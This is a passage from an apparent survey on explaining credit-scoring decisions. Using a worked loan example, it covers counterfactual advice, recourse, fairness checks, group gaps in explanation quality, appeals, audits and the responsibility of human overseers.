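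A single letter provides little of this. The applicant learns what would have worked this time, but only after the refusal has upset her plan. A published rule would let her check her position before applying, so the argument supports stable, public rules at least as strongly as it supports counterfactuals. The argument also supplements the one from self-advocacy by giving a reason to care whether advice remains valid.

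Venkatasubramanian and Alfano expect the objection that recourse puts the work on individuals, when the real problem is that one setback can leave them without a home or job. The people who need recourse most also have the least time and money to pursue it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that recourse already exists and that the well-off have most of it. For example, they can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. The two authors want to distribute recourse better while others tackle the underlying insecurity. They also propose letting relatives or appointed representatives act for people who are too ill to act for themselves, and limiting how burdensome a deployer's recommendations may be. If even the easiest route exceeds the limit, the deployer would still disclose it but warn that it may not be worth taking.

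### Who chooses the advice

The applicant needs ten more points, and three single changes would each provide exactly that.

| Change the lender discloses | Her new score | What she would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 40 | 40 + 40 − 10 − 10 = 60 | Look for better-paid work |
| No debt | 40 + 30 − 0 − 10 = 60 | Use her savings to pay it off |
| No missed payments | 40 + 30 − 10 − 0 = 60 | Check whether the record is right |

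Whoever picks the row influences how she spends the next year. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because the lender is supposed to respect her autonomy but has to decide what is good for her. To choose well, it would need to know whether she is ill, has a new baby or plans to go back to college. Collecting those facts would invade her privacy, which is part of autonomy. Barocas and colleagues concede that people sometimes gain control by giving up information, as clients do with lawyers. But lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest, which lenders ordinarily don't have.

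A lender may instead choose its advice to serve its own interests. Loans come at different interest rates, and the changes an applicant needs to make to qualify for a low rate may differ from those she needs for a high one. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could base its advice on the rate that earns it the most. An applicant who followed that advice might never learn that a different change would have got her a better rate.

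Design choices can steer people less visibly. In the method of Ustun and colleagues, someone must assign a cost to each action. A lender that sells debt consolidation loans could assign a low cost to paying off debts, and its software would then keep recommending the changes that bring in business. This would be manipulation, even though every letter would be true and no employee would have picked the advice by hand, because the lender would be using the applicant's trust in neutral-looking advice to serve an undisclosed aim. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that the push for advice people can act on invites what they call explanation hacking, and cite research suggesting that counterfactuals can be manipulated.

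A lender can test its design by asking whether it would be willing to print the selection rule in the letter. "We chose the change that most people in your position found easiest" would pass, but "We chose the change that sells our other products" would not. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require lenders to disclose the method behind their explanations, and they suggest exploring a duty to act in the recipient's interest, like a lawyer's. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend that panels of affected people and outside experts, rather than programmers, decide what counts as actionable. They note that some Americans with large student loans may never manage to pay them down and can rarely clear them through bankruptcy, even though paying down debt looks like something anyone could do.

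Giving the applicant all three rows, or a calculator for trying out her own figures, would remove much of the lender's power to steer her. Either would also reveal more of the model.

### When one change causes another

Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that an income of 40 would be enough. She takes a training course, gets a job that pays 40 and reapplies. But she borrowed 3 to pay for the course, so her debt is now 8 and her score is

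40 + 40 − 2 × 8 − 10 = 54

and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed that everything else would stay the same. With the extra debt, she would have needed an income of 46. A pay rise from her existing employer would have required no loan, and 40 would have been enough.

Barocas and colleagues give a similar example with a model that considers length of employment. Someone told to earn more may change employers, which raises her income but resets her length of employment to zero. If the lender never mentioned length of employment, she could not have known to protect it. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of short lists of changes. They suggest adding a list of things that must not change, or recommending slightly more than the minimum.

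Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, offer a more thorough solution. They add a causal model, a set of equations describing how each input affects the others in the real world. The search then looks for an action, works out its side effects, and checks the applicant's resulting inputs against the lender's model. In symbols, it finds the set of actions A that solves

minimise cost(A; x) subject to f(x_A) = approval

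where x_A is what her inputs would become after she had acted and the consequences had followed. Karimi and colleagues prove that advice taken directly from a counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the inputs a person changes have no effect on the others.

Side effects can help as well as hurt. In one of their examples, someone earns $75,000, has $25,000 in the bank, and gets a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would set a target of $100,000 in salary or $30,000 in savings. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise to $85,000 would add $3,000 to savings and be enough for the loan (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The applicant might benefit in the same way. If she earned 6 more and used part of it to reduce her debt to 3, she would score 40 + 36 − 6 − 10 = 60 with an income of 36, below the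 40 that the lender asked for.

Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people in a German credit dataset. Ordinary counterfactual advice required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on how the researchers measured effort and on causal equations they estimated from the data. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences several inputs at once. A lender can seldom be sure of that, and doesn't know how this applicant would raise her income.

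Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that accurate ones are very hard to build and that people checking their records for mistakes don't need them. They are right about checking records, since deleting a wrongly recorded missed payment doesn't affect an applicant's income or debt. But their argument doesn't justify leaving out a causal model when advising her to earn more. A lender without a causal model can at least state the conditions that must hold when she reapplies, such as an income of 40 with a debt no higher than 5. She can then work out the side effects of her own plans, which she knows better than the lender does.

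### Whether the advice binds the lender

Advice can also fail because the lender changes its rule. Suppose the applicant takes a year to reach an income of 40 without borrowing. She scores 60, but the lender has meanwhile raised the threshold to 65, so it refuses her even though she did everything it asked.

*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) warns of this problem in general terms. Barocas and colleagues explain why it is likely in credit, where lenders routinely retrain their models. A recession may change who repays. Borrowers may also change their behaviour in response to the explanations, so advice can become outdated partly because many people follow it. Some advice never works, as Arunkumar found with explanations that left out other grounds for refusal.

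A lender could recommend a margin of safety. With an income of 45, the applicant would have scored 65 points and still qualified after the change. But she would have had to raise her income by another 5 to guard against a change that might never have happened, and no margin covers every possible change.

Alternatively, the lender could keep its word. Wachter and colleagues suggest that it could agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano offer two legal models. American law forbids punishing people under rules made after the event, and by analogy a lender's advice would remain valid indefinitely or until a stated expiry date. European law applies the milder of the old and new rules. Under this model, the applicant would still pass with 60 if the threshold rose to 65, and would need an income of only 35 if it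 fell to 55. If neither rule were clearly milder, she could choose between them.

The lender can reasonably object that it presumably raised the threshold because it expects more defaults, and it would now have to make loans it considers too risky. It also looks unfair that a newcomer with the same score of 60 would be refused. But the newcomer did not spend a year acting on the lender's instructions, and the lender can limit its losses by choosing when the promise expires. The promise has to last long enough for the applicant to make the change, since three months is useless to someone who needs a year to raise her income. If the lender is unwilling to make any promise, it should state prominently that the rule may change, so that the applicant can decide how much time and effort to put into meeting it.

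### Gaining power while coming under it

Binding advice would be more reliable but would also give people a stronger incentive to obey. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk distinguishes a person's power to achieve her aims from the power others have over her. A correct counterfactual increases what she can achieve, but it also lets whoever runs the system change her behaviour. She has to take it on authority, because it does not show her the reasons for the decision or how reliable the procedure is.

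Pamuk's main example is child protection. Some American authorities use software such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to estimate the risk that a child will come to harm at home. She imagines such a system giving parents counterfactuals about how to keep a child or get one back. The advice might include keeping the house clean or arriving on time for appointments, but also giving up alcohol, having mental health treatment or moving to a new home. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Poor families, who are disproportionately involved with these services, would be subject to most of this control.

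Caseworkers already give parents instructions of this kind. Pamuk argues that software would make matters worse, because parents could no longer plead their case with a person and would find it harder to understand how the advice is linked to the result. Parents who complied would also make the model's predictions look more accurate, making the model harder to reform.

Defenders of recourse can reply that the authority has power over the parents whether or not it advises them. Without advice, they would be just as subject to that power and less able to get their child back. Pamuk accepts that the advice helps people, but answers that "empowering subjection is still subjection". She wants governments to justify the whole system to the public by standards citizens have settled politically, so that people can challenge the terms instead of adapting to them.

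Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that advice can shift the blame. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used illegal, flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no furniture and installed fountains along the walls. A lender with an unjustifiable rule does something similar if it tells applicants only how to satisfy the rule.

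These criticisms are strongest where the stakes are high, the advice is intrusive and nobody has justified the rule. They count against sending counterfactuals alone. A parent who received the advice with the reasons for it, and could dispute both before someone with the authority to change them, would be much better off than one who received only the advice, or nothing. Pamuk herself says that the power is troubling because the selection is partial, and that complete counterfactuals need not be troubling. For a formula with three inputs, the lender can provide complete counterfactuals by publishing the formula.

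### Choosing between advice, reasons and the rule

The explanation that best respects the applicant's autonomy depends on what she is trying to decide. If she wants to know whether the lender has the correct facts about her, she needs the reasons for its decision and the values it has on file.

If the facts are right and she wants to reapply soon, counterfactuals serve her best, provided the lender offers several and she could realistically act on them. If she can't change the result, the lender should give her its main reasons without presenting them as advice.

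The full rule is best for someone who objects to it or is planning years ahead, as long as she can follow it and the lender also justifies it. It also lets her find solutions that nobody offered her. With the formula, she could discover that an income of 34 and a debt of 2 would be enough, since 40 + 34 − 4 − 10 = 60, and this may be easier than any of the three single changes. For a model with hundreds of inputs, the closest substitute would be a general description of the rule and a calculator.

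The lender doesn't know which of these situations the applicant is in, so its letter has to let her decide. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano recommend wording that covers both appeal and reapplication. For this refusal, it might read:

"Our records show an income of 30, a debt of 5 and one missed payment. We would have approved you without the missed payment. If any of these facts is wrong, you can contact the person named below. Otherwise, we will approve you if you reapply within 18 months with no further missed payments and either an income of at least 40 and a debt of no more than 5, or an income of at least 30 and no debt. Other combinations may also be enough, and you can try them in our online calculator."

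The lender can safely write "at least" and "no more than" because more income and less debt never lower a score under this formula. With a model like the one that approved a person at 66% of her credit limit but not at 55%, the lender would first have to check every value the wording allows.

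## Fairness: detecting bias and explaining to everyone equally well

A refusal letter can be true and give usable advice even when the formula behind the decision puts women at a disadvantage. The formula can also be fair while the letters are less accurate, or harder to follow, for some groups than for others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) criticizes earlier surveys for treating unfair explanations as a by-product of unfair decisions or of poor explanations generally, and argues that they deserve study in their own right.

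### Explanations as evidence of fair treatment

In 2016 the *LA Times* described how Bank of America refused a credit card to a Californian named Joseph, who had an excellent credit score of 820. In its letter, the bank partly blamed another score, from the company SageStream. Joseph asked SageStream how its neural network had scored him, but got no satisfactory answer. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) uses his case to argue that people in his position can and should value an explanation as evidence of whether the decision was fair.

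Counterfactuals supply evidence of fairness in two ways. Positive evidence shows that some change within the applicant's control would have led to approval, while negative evidence shows that changing something irrelevant, such as her sex, would not have. Both rely on a liberal egalitarian idea of fairness, under which a lender may treat people differently only because of things they could plausibly have controlled. It would be unfair to mark someone down for her parents' lack of education, even if parents' education predicted repayment. Control comes in degrees, so "you would have passed with $2,000 less debt" is better evidence of fairness than "you would have passed with $5,000 less debt and a different career".

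The credit formula seems to do well on both counts. The applicant would have passed if she had no debt, and changing her sex in the lender's records would leave her score at 50, because the formula has no input for sex.

The article rejects attributions from LIME and SHAP as evidence because they don't tell a person what would have produced a different result. It also denies that lenders owe anyone recourse. It argues that an unjust refusal blocks an applicant's opportunities, but that a lender that refuses her fairly owes her no more advice than it owes a stranger. This is a reasonable argument against a duty to coach applicants, but it has less force against telling them what would have been enough for approval, since that is often the same counterfactual that serves as positive evidence.

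Changing only someone's sex is harder to define. Suppose men with the applicant's work history typically earn 10 more than she does. If the lender changes only the entry for sex, she still scores 50 and the refusal looks fair. If it also raises her pay to match the men's, she scores 60 and passes. Critics of such tests object that race, for example, is not a simple attribute that can be changed while the rest of the person stays the same. The article replies that the test really changes the features that best predict race, and that the result is still evidence. But someone then has to choose which features to change, and in the applicant's case that choice determines whether the refusal looks fair.

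### Why a zero for sex proves little

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles that link explanations to fairness. It found that many of their claims were vague, lacked moral argument, or went beyond what the methods can do. Some of the articles treat a low attribution to a protected characteristic as a guarantee that the model approves groups at equal rates. Deck and colleagues point out that a low attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal rates.

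Checking whether a model uses sex isn't enough to detect bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Suppose the lender adds a rule that deducts ten points for a career break in the past five years, and that 40% of women who apply have had one but only 5% of men. The rule costs women an average of 4 points and men 0.5. An attribution method would correctly give sex a contribution of zero, since the formula never uses it. With hundreds of inputs, the information about sex could be spread so thinly that no single input looks suspicious. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) identified members of the minority group from the other inputs better than chance in all four standard datasets they tested.

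A large attribution to a protected characteristic also does not prove that a model is unfair. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests, which some students can afford to prepare for and retake. The same score may then predict different college results for different groups, and a model that knows a student's group can adjust for this. Without that information, the model could fit the majority best. In lending, American law prevents such adjustments for sex by forbidding lenders to consider it.

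Whether the career-break rule is unfair depends on why people take breaks. Deck and colleagues, citing Reuben Binns, observe that calling a model fair because it ignores sex assumes that differences between groups come from personal choices and not from structural injustice. Someone who thinks women freely choose career breaks may accept the rule, but someone who thinks women take them because everyone expects them to look after relatives will not. No explanation method can settle this disagreement, but one that reveals the rule lets people argue about whether it is fair.

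A lender may prefer explanations that don't reveal bias. Deck and colleagues describe an attack that made protected characteristics appear less important to a model while making its outcomes more unequal. They cite a proof that a person who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot detect this kind of manipulation. They also cite an experiment that suggests companies have an incentive to choose whichever explanation is least likely to provoke a complaint of unfairness. Alikhademi and Drobina found in *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (2021) that many prominent explanation tools lacked features that could be critical for detecting bias. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, post-hoc methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs still cannot reliably certify that it is fair.

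### What group statistics add

An auditor can often find bias faster by counting decisions. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the lender approves 480 of the women and 700 of the men. The ratio of the approval rates is

48% ÷ 70% = 0.69

American anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The auditor can calculate this ratio without an explanation method. The auditor might never notice the pattern by reading the refusal letters one at a time, because each could truthfully cite a career break.

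A low ratio doesn't prove unfairness, because the groups may differ in how often they repay. A closer test compares only people who would have repaid. If the lender refuses 40% of these women and 20% of these men, it can't defend the difference by saying that women repay less often. But it can calculate these figures only if it has lent to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. It may also have no record of applicants' sex. To study bias in lending in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had to invent the borrowers' sex because their real loan records did not include it.

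Explanations become more useful once the numbers have shown a gap. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023), which concludes that explanations strongly support fairness, describes a study in which LIME showed that models predicting reoffending by young people relied largely on static facts about them. That finding suggests where to look for bias, but it doesn't measure how differently the models treated each group. The lender could test a similar finding by removing the career-break rule and running all 2,000 applications again. If it then approved 590 women and 710 men, the ratio would rise to 0.83 and the gap in approval rates would fall from 22 points to 12, so the rule would account for a little under half of the gap.

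Statistics can miss problems too, such as a mistake in one woman's file or a model that favours some women and penalises others without changing the total. Individual explanations can expose such cases, so a lender needs both statistics and individual explanations.

### Whether people notice and correct unfair decisions

Many lenders rely on a loan officer to catch a model's unfair recommendations, and hope that explanations will help. Goyal and colleagues tested whether explanations do help, in a study of 350 members of the public. They took records from the lending website Prosper, assigned each borrower a sex so that women more often repaid late, and trained biased models on the result. Some models used the borrower's sex, while others used the borrower's university, which might be a women's college. Each participant first judged ten applicants, five women and five men. The model recommended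 approving two of the women and three of the men. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had affected the recommendation.

When the chart included sex, participants were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair, but when the bias came through women's colleges, the chart had no significant effect on how fair they thought the model was. In both cases, people who saw the charts approved fewer women than people who didn't. Some seem to have adopted the model's reasoning, writing that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college.

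The researchers then told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities had mostly female students. Participants with charts of the university model now approved more women, but their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On balance, people who had both the charts and the warnings made no fairer decisions than people who had neither. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". The participants were lay people judging partly artificial records, so trained loan officers might do better, but a lender would still have to show that its own officers do.

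Explanations can also make decisions look fairer without making them more accurate. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same recommendations from a model. Six were wrong, and all six followed gender stereotypes, labelling women professors as teachers or men teachers as professors. One group saw no explanations. A second group saw explanations from LIME that highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "faculty", and a third saw LIME explanations that highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband".

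| Explanation shown | Correct decisions | Effect on the gap between women and men professors mistaken for teachers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 19.3 points |
| Job-related words | 56.9% | Wider |
| Gendered words | 58.0% | 9.7 points |

In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a university summary of an experiment, Gallaga reports that people trying to tell professors from teachers were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a model when it highlighted gender instead of job-related words. They had grown suspicious of the model but were no better at telling which of its recommendations were wrong, and the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. Participants who rated the model least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%, with the same mix of good and bad overrides. Highlighting gendered words halved the gap between how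 often participants mistook women and men professors for teachers, because they made this mistake less often with women and more often with men.

Every wrong recommendation followed the stereotype, so a general push against the stereotype was bound to look helpful here, but it might not help with a different mix of errors. The result for job-related words should worry a lender more, because participants thought the model with innocent-looking reasons was fairer and corrected it less, even though the two models made identical recommendations.

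### When some groups get worse explanations

Suppose the lender explains an opaque model with a surrogate, and the surrogate gives the same decision as the model for 95% of applicants. That average could come from

0.90 × 97% + 0.10 × 77% = 87.3% + 7.7% = 95%

where 90% of applicants belong to a group for whom the surrogate matches the model 97% of the time, and the other 10% belong to a group for whom it matches only 77% of the time. Out of 10,000 applicants, it would contradict the model for 270 of the 9,000 in the larger group and 230 of the 1,000 in the smaller one. A member of the smaller group is nearly eight times as likely to receive an explanation of a decision that the model did not make.

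Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such differences in models trained on data about income, law students, intensive care patients and criminal defendants. One of their measures is

gap = match for everyone − match for the worst-served group

which is 95 − 77 = 18 points in the example. For LIME, the gap ranged from 0.1 points on the defendant data to 21.4 on the law school data, where they compared five racial groups. For surrogates of the whole model, it reached 13.5 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, so a lender can't assume that it knows where to look.

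SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its contributions then add up to the model's output for everyone. A gap appeared when the researchers limited the number of inputs it used. A lender that lists only four reasons in a letter also leaves inputs out, so it should test the shortened explanation it will send.

The researchers found no reliable way to narrow the gap. Giving extra weight to the cases that LIME's small models got wrong narrowed it on three of the four datasets when the opaque model was a neural network. Balancing the number of training examples from each group did little for surrogate trees overall, and in one case substantially widened the gap. Making the opaque model itself fairer usually helped, but when the researchers pushed the law school model almost to equality between groups, it predicted that more than 99% of students would pass the bar exam, which left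 little to explain.

Uneven errors can also hide discrimination. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

surrogate's approval gap − model's approval gap = average error for men − average error for women

where each approval gap is the men's rate minus the women's, and the error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. Suppose the model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while the surrogate approves 60% of men and 52% of women. The average error is 0 for men and 12 points for women, so a real gap of 20 points looks like one of 8. Equal match rates would not rule this out, because the errors might cancel out among men but all run in the same direction among women.

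Dai and colleagues also reported in 2022, using different measures, that explanation quality can vary between groups. The exact figures from that year may not hold for newer models, but an average can hide a badly served group whatever the model. Measuring each group's match rate is not enough, because it doesn't show whether the explanations answer that group's questions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) suggests examining explanation methods, and the values built into them, from the perspective of historically marginalised groups, and involving everyone affected in the design.

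### When approval is further away for some groups

Two groups can have equal approval rates and equally accurate letters but very different prospects after a refusal. Suppose the lender approves 70% of each group, but refused members of the first group are on average 10 points below the threshold and those of the second are 20 points below. If they change only their incomes, the average refused person needs to earn 10 more in the first group and 20 more in the second. If incomes typically rise by 4 a year in the first group and 2 in the second, that person will wait two and a half years in the first group and ten years in the second.

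Ordinary fairness statistics miss this because they count decisions at a single moment. Deck and colleagues cite work that instead compares groups by their average distance from the threshold. That average can still mislead, because in a group that averages 20 points short, everyone might be 20 short, or half might be 5 short and half 35. The lender should therefore also report what share of each group could realistically qualify before its advice expires. Deck and colleagues warn that tests of recourse usually rely on counterfactuals, which a deployer can manipulate to conceal that one group must do more than another to qualify. With the credit formula, an auditor can avoid this problem by subtracting each refused applicant's score from 60.

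A difference in recourse between groups weakens the positive evidence that the rule is fair, because a change that takes ten years is barely within a person's control. This holds even though the article that proposed this evidence denies any duty to provide recourse. The difference does not by itself show that the rule is unfair, since one group may have more debt. Sometimes the lender can reduce the difference without lowering the threshold for anyone, for example by no longer counting old missed payments that cause much of one group's shortfall but do little to predict who will repay now.

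### Language, disability and education

Goyal's and Schoeffer's teams recruited only fluent English speakers, through an online platform. Their results therefore provide little evidence about people who read English poorly or can't easily use a website, and these are the people most likely to struggle with a refusal letter. Deck and colleagues cite a formal argument that even an accurate explanation can mislead someone who doesn't understand it.

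An explanation's format can make it inaccessible to some people. In Schoeffer's experiment, a word's colour showed which job it pointed to, and the strength of the colour showed how much the word mattered. A colour-blind reader might miss the distinction, and software that reads text aloud to blind people would normally skip it. A lender can put this kind of information in a sentence, such as "your missed payment took ten points off your score". An online calculator needs an equivalent by telephone or on paper.

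Translation can change the conditions that an explanation states. The lender promises in its letter to approve the applicant at an income of 40 with a debt of "no more than 5". A translator who writes "less than 5" would tell the applicant, who owes exactly 5, that she must first pay some of it off. The lender should turn the conditions in each translation back into numbers and run them through the formula.

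Simplifying has a similar danger. "Get your income up to 40" is easier to read than the full offer, but it would mislead someone who borrows to pay for training. For readers with little schooling, the lender should shorten the sentences and keep the conditions, perhaps adding an example of someone who qualifies and someone who doesn't. Some people will need to talk to an adviser or have a relative or supporter present. If the lender offers every format to everyone, nobody has to disclose a disability or admit to reading badly to get help.

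Averages can hide these failures as well. Suppose 84% of fluent readers understand the letter but only 50% of less fluent readers do, and the less fluent make up a tenth of the trial. The overall figure is 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 50% = 80.6%, which would meet the lender's target of 80%. Testing each group separately takes many more readers. With understanding at around 80%, the lender would need about 500 people in each group to measure the difference between groups to within five percentage points.

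### Fairness checks for a chosen method

The pass marks below are again invented, apart from the ratio of 0.8.

| Check | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Compare approval rates between groups without using any explanations | A ratio is below 0.8 and the lender cannot justify it |
| Remove each suspected proxy and run past applications again | The gap shrinks and the lender has no good reason for using that input |
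| Explain a test model that discriminates through a known proxy | The method gives sex a zero and does not draw attention to the proxy |
| Measure the accuracy of the explanations for each group, at the length applicants will receive | Any group falls more than five points below another |
| Compare the surrogate's approval gap with the model's | The surrogate makes the model look noticeably fairer than it is |
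| Compare how far refused applicants are from approval, and how long the change would take | Few people in one group could qualify in time, and the lender has not looked for an equally accurate rule that would help them |
| Test every language and format on the people who need it | Understanding differs by more than five points |
| Give loan officers biased recommendations, with and without explanations | With explanations, they wrongly refuse more people from the disadvantaged group |

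If the lender fails on approval rates, proxies or distance from approval, it has to change its model or its rule, since a better explanation would only describe the problem more clearly. The other failures are reasons to repair or replace the explanation method. Results for small groups are less precise. If the lender has only 100 cases from a group and measures a match of 77%, the true figure could easily be eight points higher or lower, so the lender should collect more cases or check those applicants' letters individually rather than count the method as having passed.

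## Accountability: explanations for appeal, audit and responsibility

A lender that finds a fault in its model or its letters may not fix it unless somebody can make it. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, treat accountability as a relation between parties. They use Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. For the credit refusal, the actor is the lender, and the forum might be an appeals officer, a regulator or a court.

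The applicant can't impose consequences herself, but she can take her letter to a forum. Metcalf and colleagues add the public as a third party, because regulators that depend on companies' cooperation tend to adopt the companies' priorities. They also warn that developers write most of the documents a forum would rely on. A developer can choose what to record and may prefer not to look for harms, because it could be liable for ignoring dangers it knew about.

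Gillis and Simons argue in *Explanation &lt; Justification* that the right form of explanation depends on who is justifying what to whom. An applicant appealing a decision, an auditor inspecting the system and an investigator trying to find out which person was at fault need different things from an explanation method.

### Matching methods to purposes

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists six purposes of explanations: clarity, compliance, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. It then suggests methods for different people. The table gives part of the scheme.

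| Who needs the explanation | When | Scope | Suggested methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Before use | Whole model | Interpretable models, adversarial examples, influential training examples |
| Investigator after an incident | Afterwards | Whole model and single outputs | Permutation importance, SHAP, counterfactuals |
| Expert user, such as a loan officer | With the decision | Whole model and single outputs | Interpretable models, permutation importance, counterfactuals |
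| Person affected | With the decision, and perhaps later | Single output | Interpretable models, SHAP, DeepLIFT |

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs after an analyst shuffles the values of one input. DeepLIFT is an attribution method for neural networks.

McDermid and colleagues offer the scheme as a starting point. The last row is its weakest part, because a SHAP value can identify what counted against the applicant without helping her show that the lender was wrong.

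More importantly, McDermid and colleagues argue that none of these methods can justify a decision. A method may show that the model gives missed payments a large weight, but it does so only because that weight worked well in training. To learn why the lender accepts the weight, somebody has to ask the people who chose the training data, set the target and decided which errors to tolerate. McDermid and colleagues therefore want organisations to explain those human decisions as well as the model.

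### What an appeal needs

Someone who appeals a refusal says it was a mistake, whereas someone seeking recourse accepts it and tries to change her circumstances. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving the person affected by a decision information she can use to demand that it be revoked.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this more precise by separating three decisions:

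the ideal decision: approve if she would repay

the warranted decision: approve if p(x) > τ

the actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

For a loan applicant, let x be her true facts, p(x) the real chance that someone with those facts repays, and τ the chance of repayment that the lender requires. The lender has only the facts on file, x̃, and its model's estimate, p̂. The applicant has grounds for appeal if the actual decision differs from the one the lender would reach by applying its model to her true facts, or from the one it would reach by comparing p(x) with τ. This holds the lender to its own standards, so she doesn't have to persuade it to adopt new ones.

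Freiesleben and colleagues find that common explanation methods provide weak grounds for appeal. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved a rejected applicant's chances. That looks wrong and suggests that the model makes an error on some cases similar to hers. But the error might affect only people who ask for larger loans, and the decision to refuse her a loan might be correct. They reach similar conclusions about counterfactual explanations.

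They identify three better kinds of evidence. The first is a factual error, such as a record of a missed payment that never happened. The second is evidence the lender overlooked that would have reversed the decision, perhaps the applicant's letter about being in hospital. The third is disagreement between equally good models, as when a formula that leaves out debt is as accurate as the lender's but would have approved her.

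The third kind is harder to turn into a rule. A lender with many good models could probably find one that approves almost any borderline applicant, but approving all of them might be expensive. When the models disagree, having a person reconsider the application seems better than approving it automatically. The applicant can't discover the disagreement herself because she has no access to the other models.

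To use the first two kinds of evidence, she needs reasons specific enough to rebut. "Payment history" is too vague, but if the letter names the account, the month and the credit bureau that reported the missed payment, she can answer with a bank statement. If a loan officer made the final decision, she also needs to know how the officer used the model's recommendation, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out.

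*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge to a decision can fail. A person may receive no reasons, or reasons that she can't check. She may have evidence but nowhere to submit it, or face a reviewer who follows no clear standard. She may also win, but nobody corrects the record. Explanation methods mainly address the first failure, the lack of reasons.

Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about automated decisions. Among the cases that had ended, claimants with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and claimants without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Access did not necessarily cause this difference. Stewart acknowledges strong selection effects, and a single researcher classified all the cases. In borderline cases, the researcher recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims, so stronger cases were probably more likely to be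 counted as having access. Six cases against online platforms failed despite full access because American law shielded the platforms from liability.

Stewart proposes letting people who cannot see the model submit altered inputs to the system and check whether the result changes. The applicant could enter zero missed payments and see her score rise to 60. This would prove that the record affected her score, but she would still need the bank statement to prove that the record was wrong.

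### What an audit needs

An auditor needs evidence about the whole system. In an American case that Stewart describes, the federal employment regulator could compare results across applicants, which allowed it to show that a company's hiring software filtered out older ones. The company settled for $365,000.

Explanations of the whole model can also raise questions that accuracy figures would not. McDermid and colleagues compared two neural networks that predicted when intensive care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. The first was right 86.5% of the time and the second 87.1%. DeepLIFT gave ethnicity, sex and age almost no importance in the first network, but gave sex and age more importance in the second. McDermid and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the first network is less biased. But it gives a regulator a reason to ask the developers why they chose one network over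 the other.

The auditor can rerun the stored model to check past scores and explanations, but she can't learn from it who set the ten-point deduction for a missed payment or whether anyone considered a smaller one. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) recommends keeping records of a system's commissioning, development and operation, and of any later investigation.

Outside bodies often lack the access they need to audit an AI system. Edwards and Veale (2018) argue in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that such a body needs the training data, inputs, outputs and models together to establish whether a system breaks the law. They found no reported British case in which a court had ordered anyone to disclose a decision support system's source code to the parties. They suggest secure depositories, like those that let researchers analyse sensitive public data, where reviewers could examine models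 without exposing personal records.

### Who can fairly be held responsible

Many deployers put a person in charge of checking the model's output and treat her as responsible for the result. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what she needs before this is fair:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects
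- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including what she could do about it
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it out

Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who meets these three conditions is morally responsible. To be effective, she also needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risks she is there to watch for. All of this comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a particular job.

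For a person overseeing an AI system, an explanation can improve only epistemic access, meaning her understanding of the system and its decisions. Suppose a system refuses a loan and shows the loan officer the applicant's score, a chart of the reasons, and a button for overriding the refusal. If her manager reverses every override, the button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. She may understand the refusal perfectly, but she isn't responsible for failing to prevent it.

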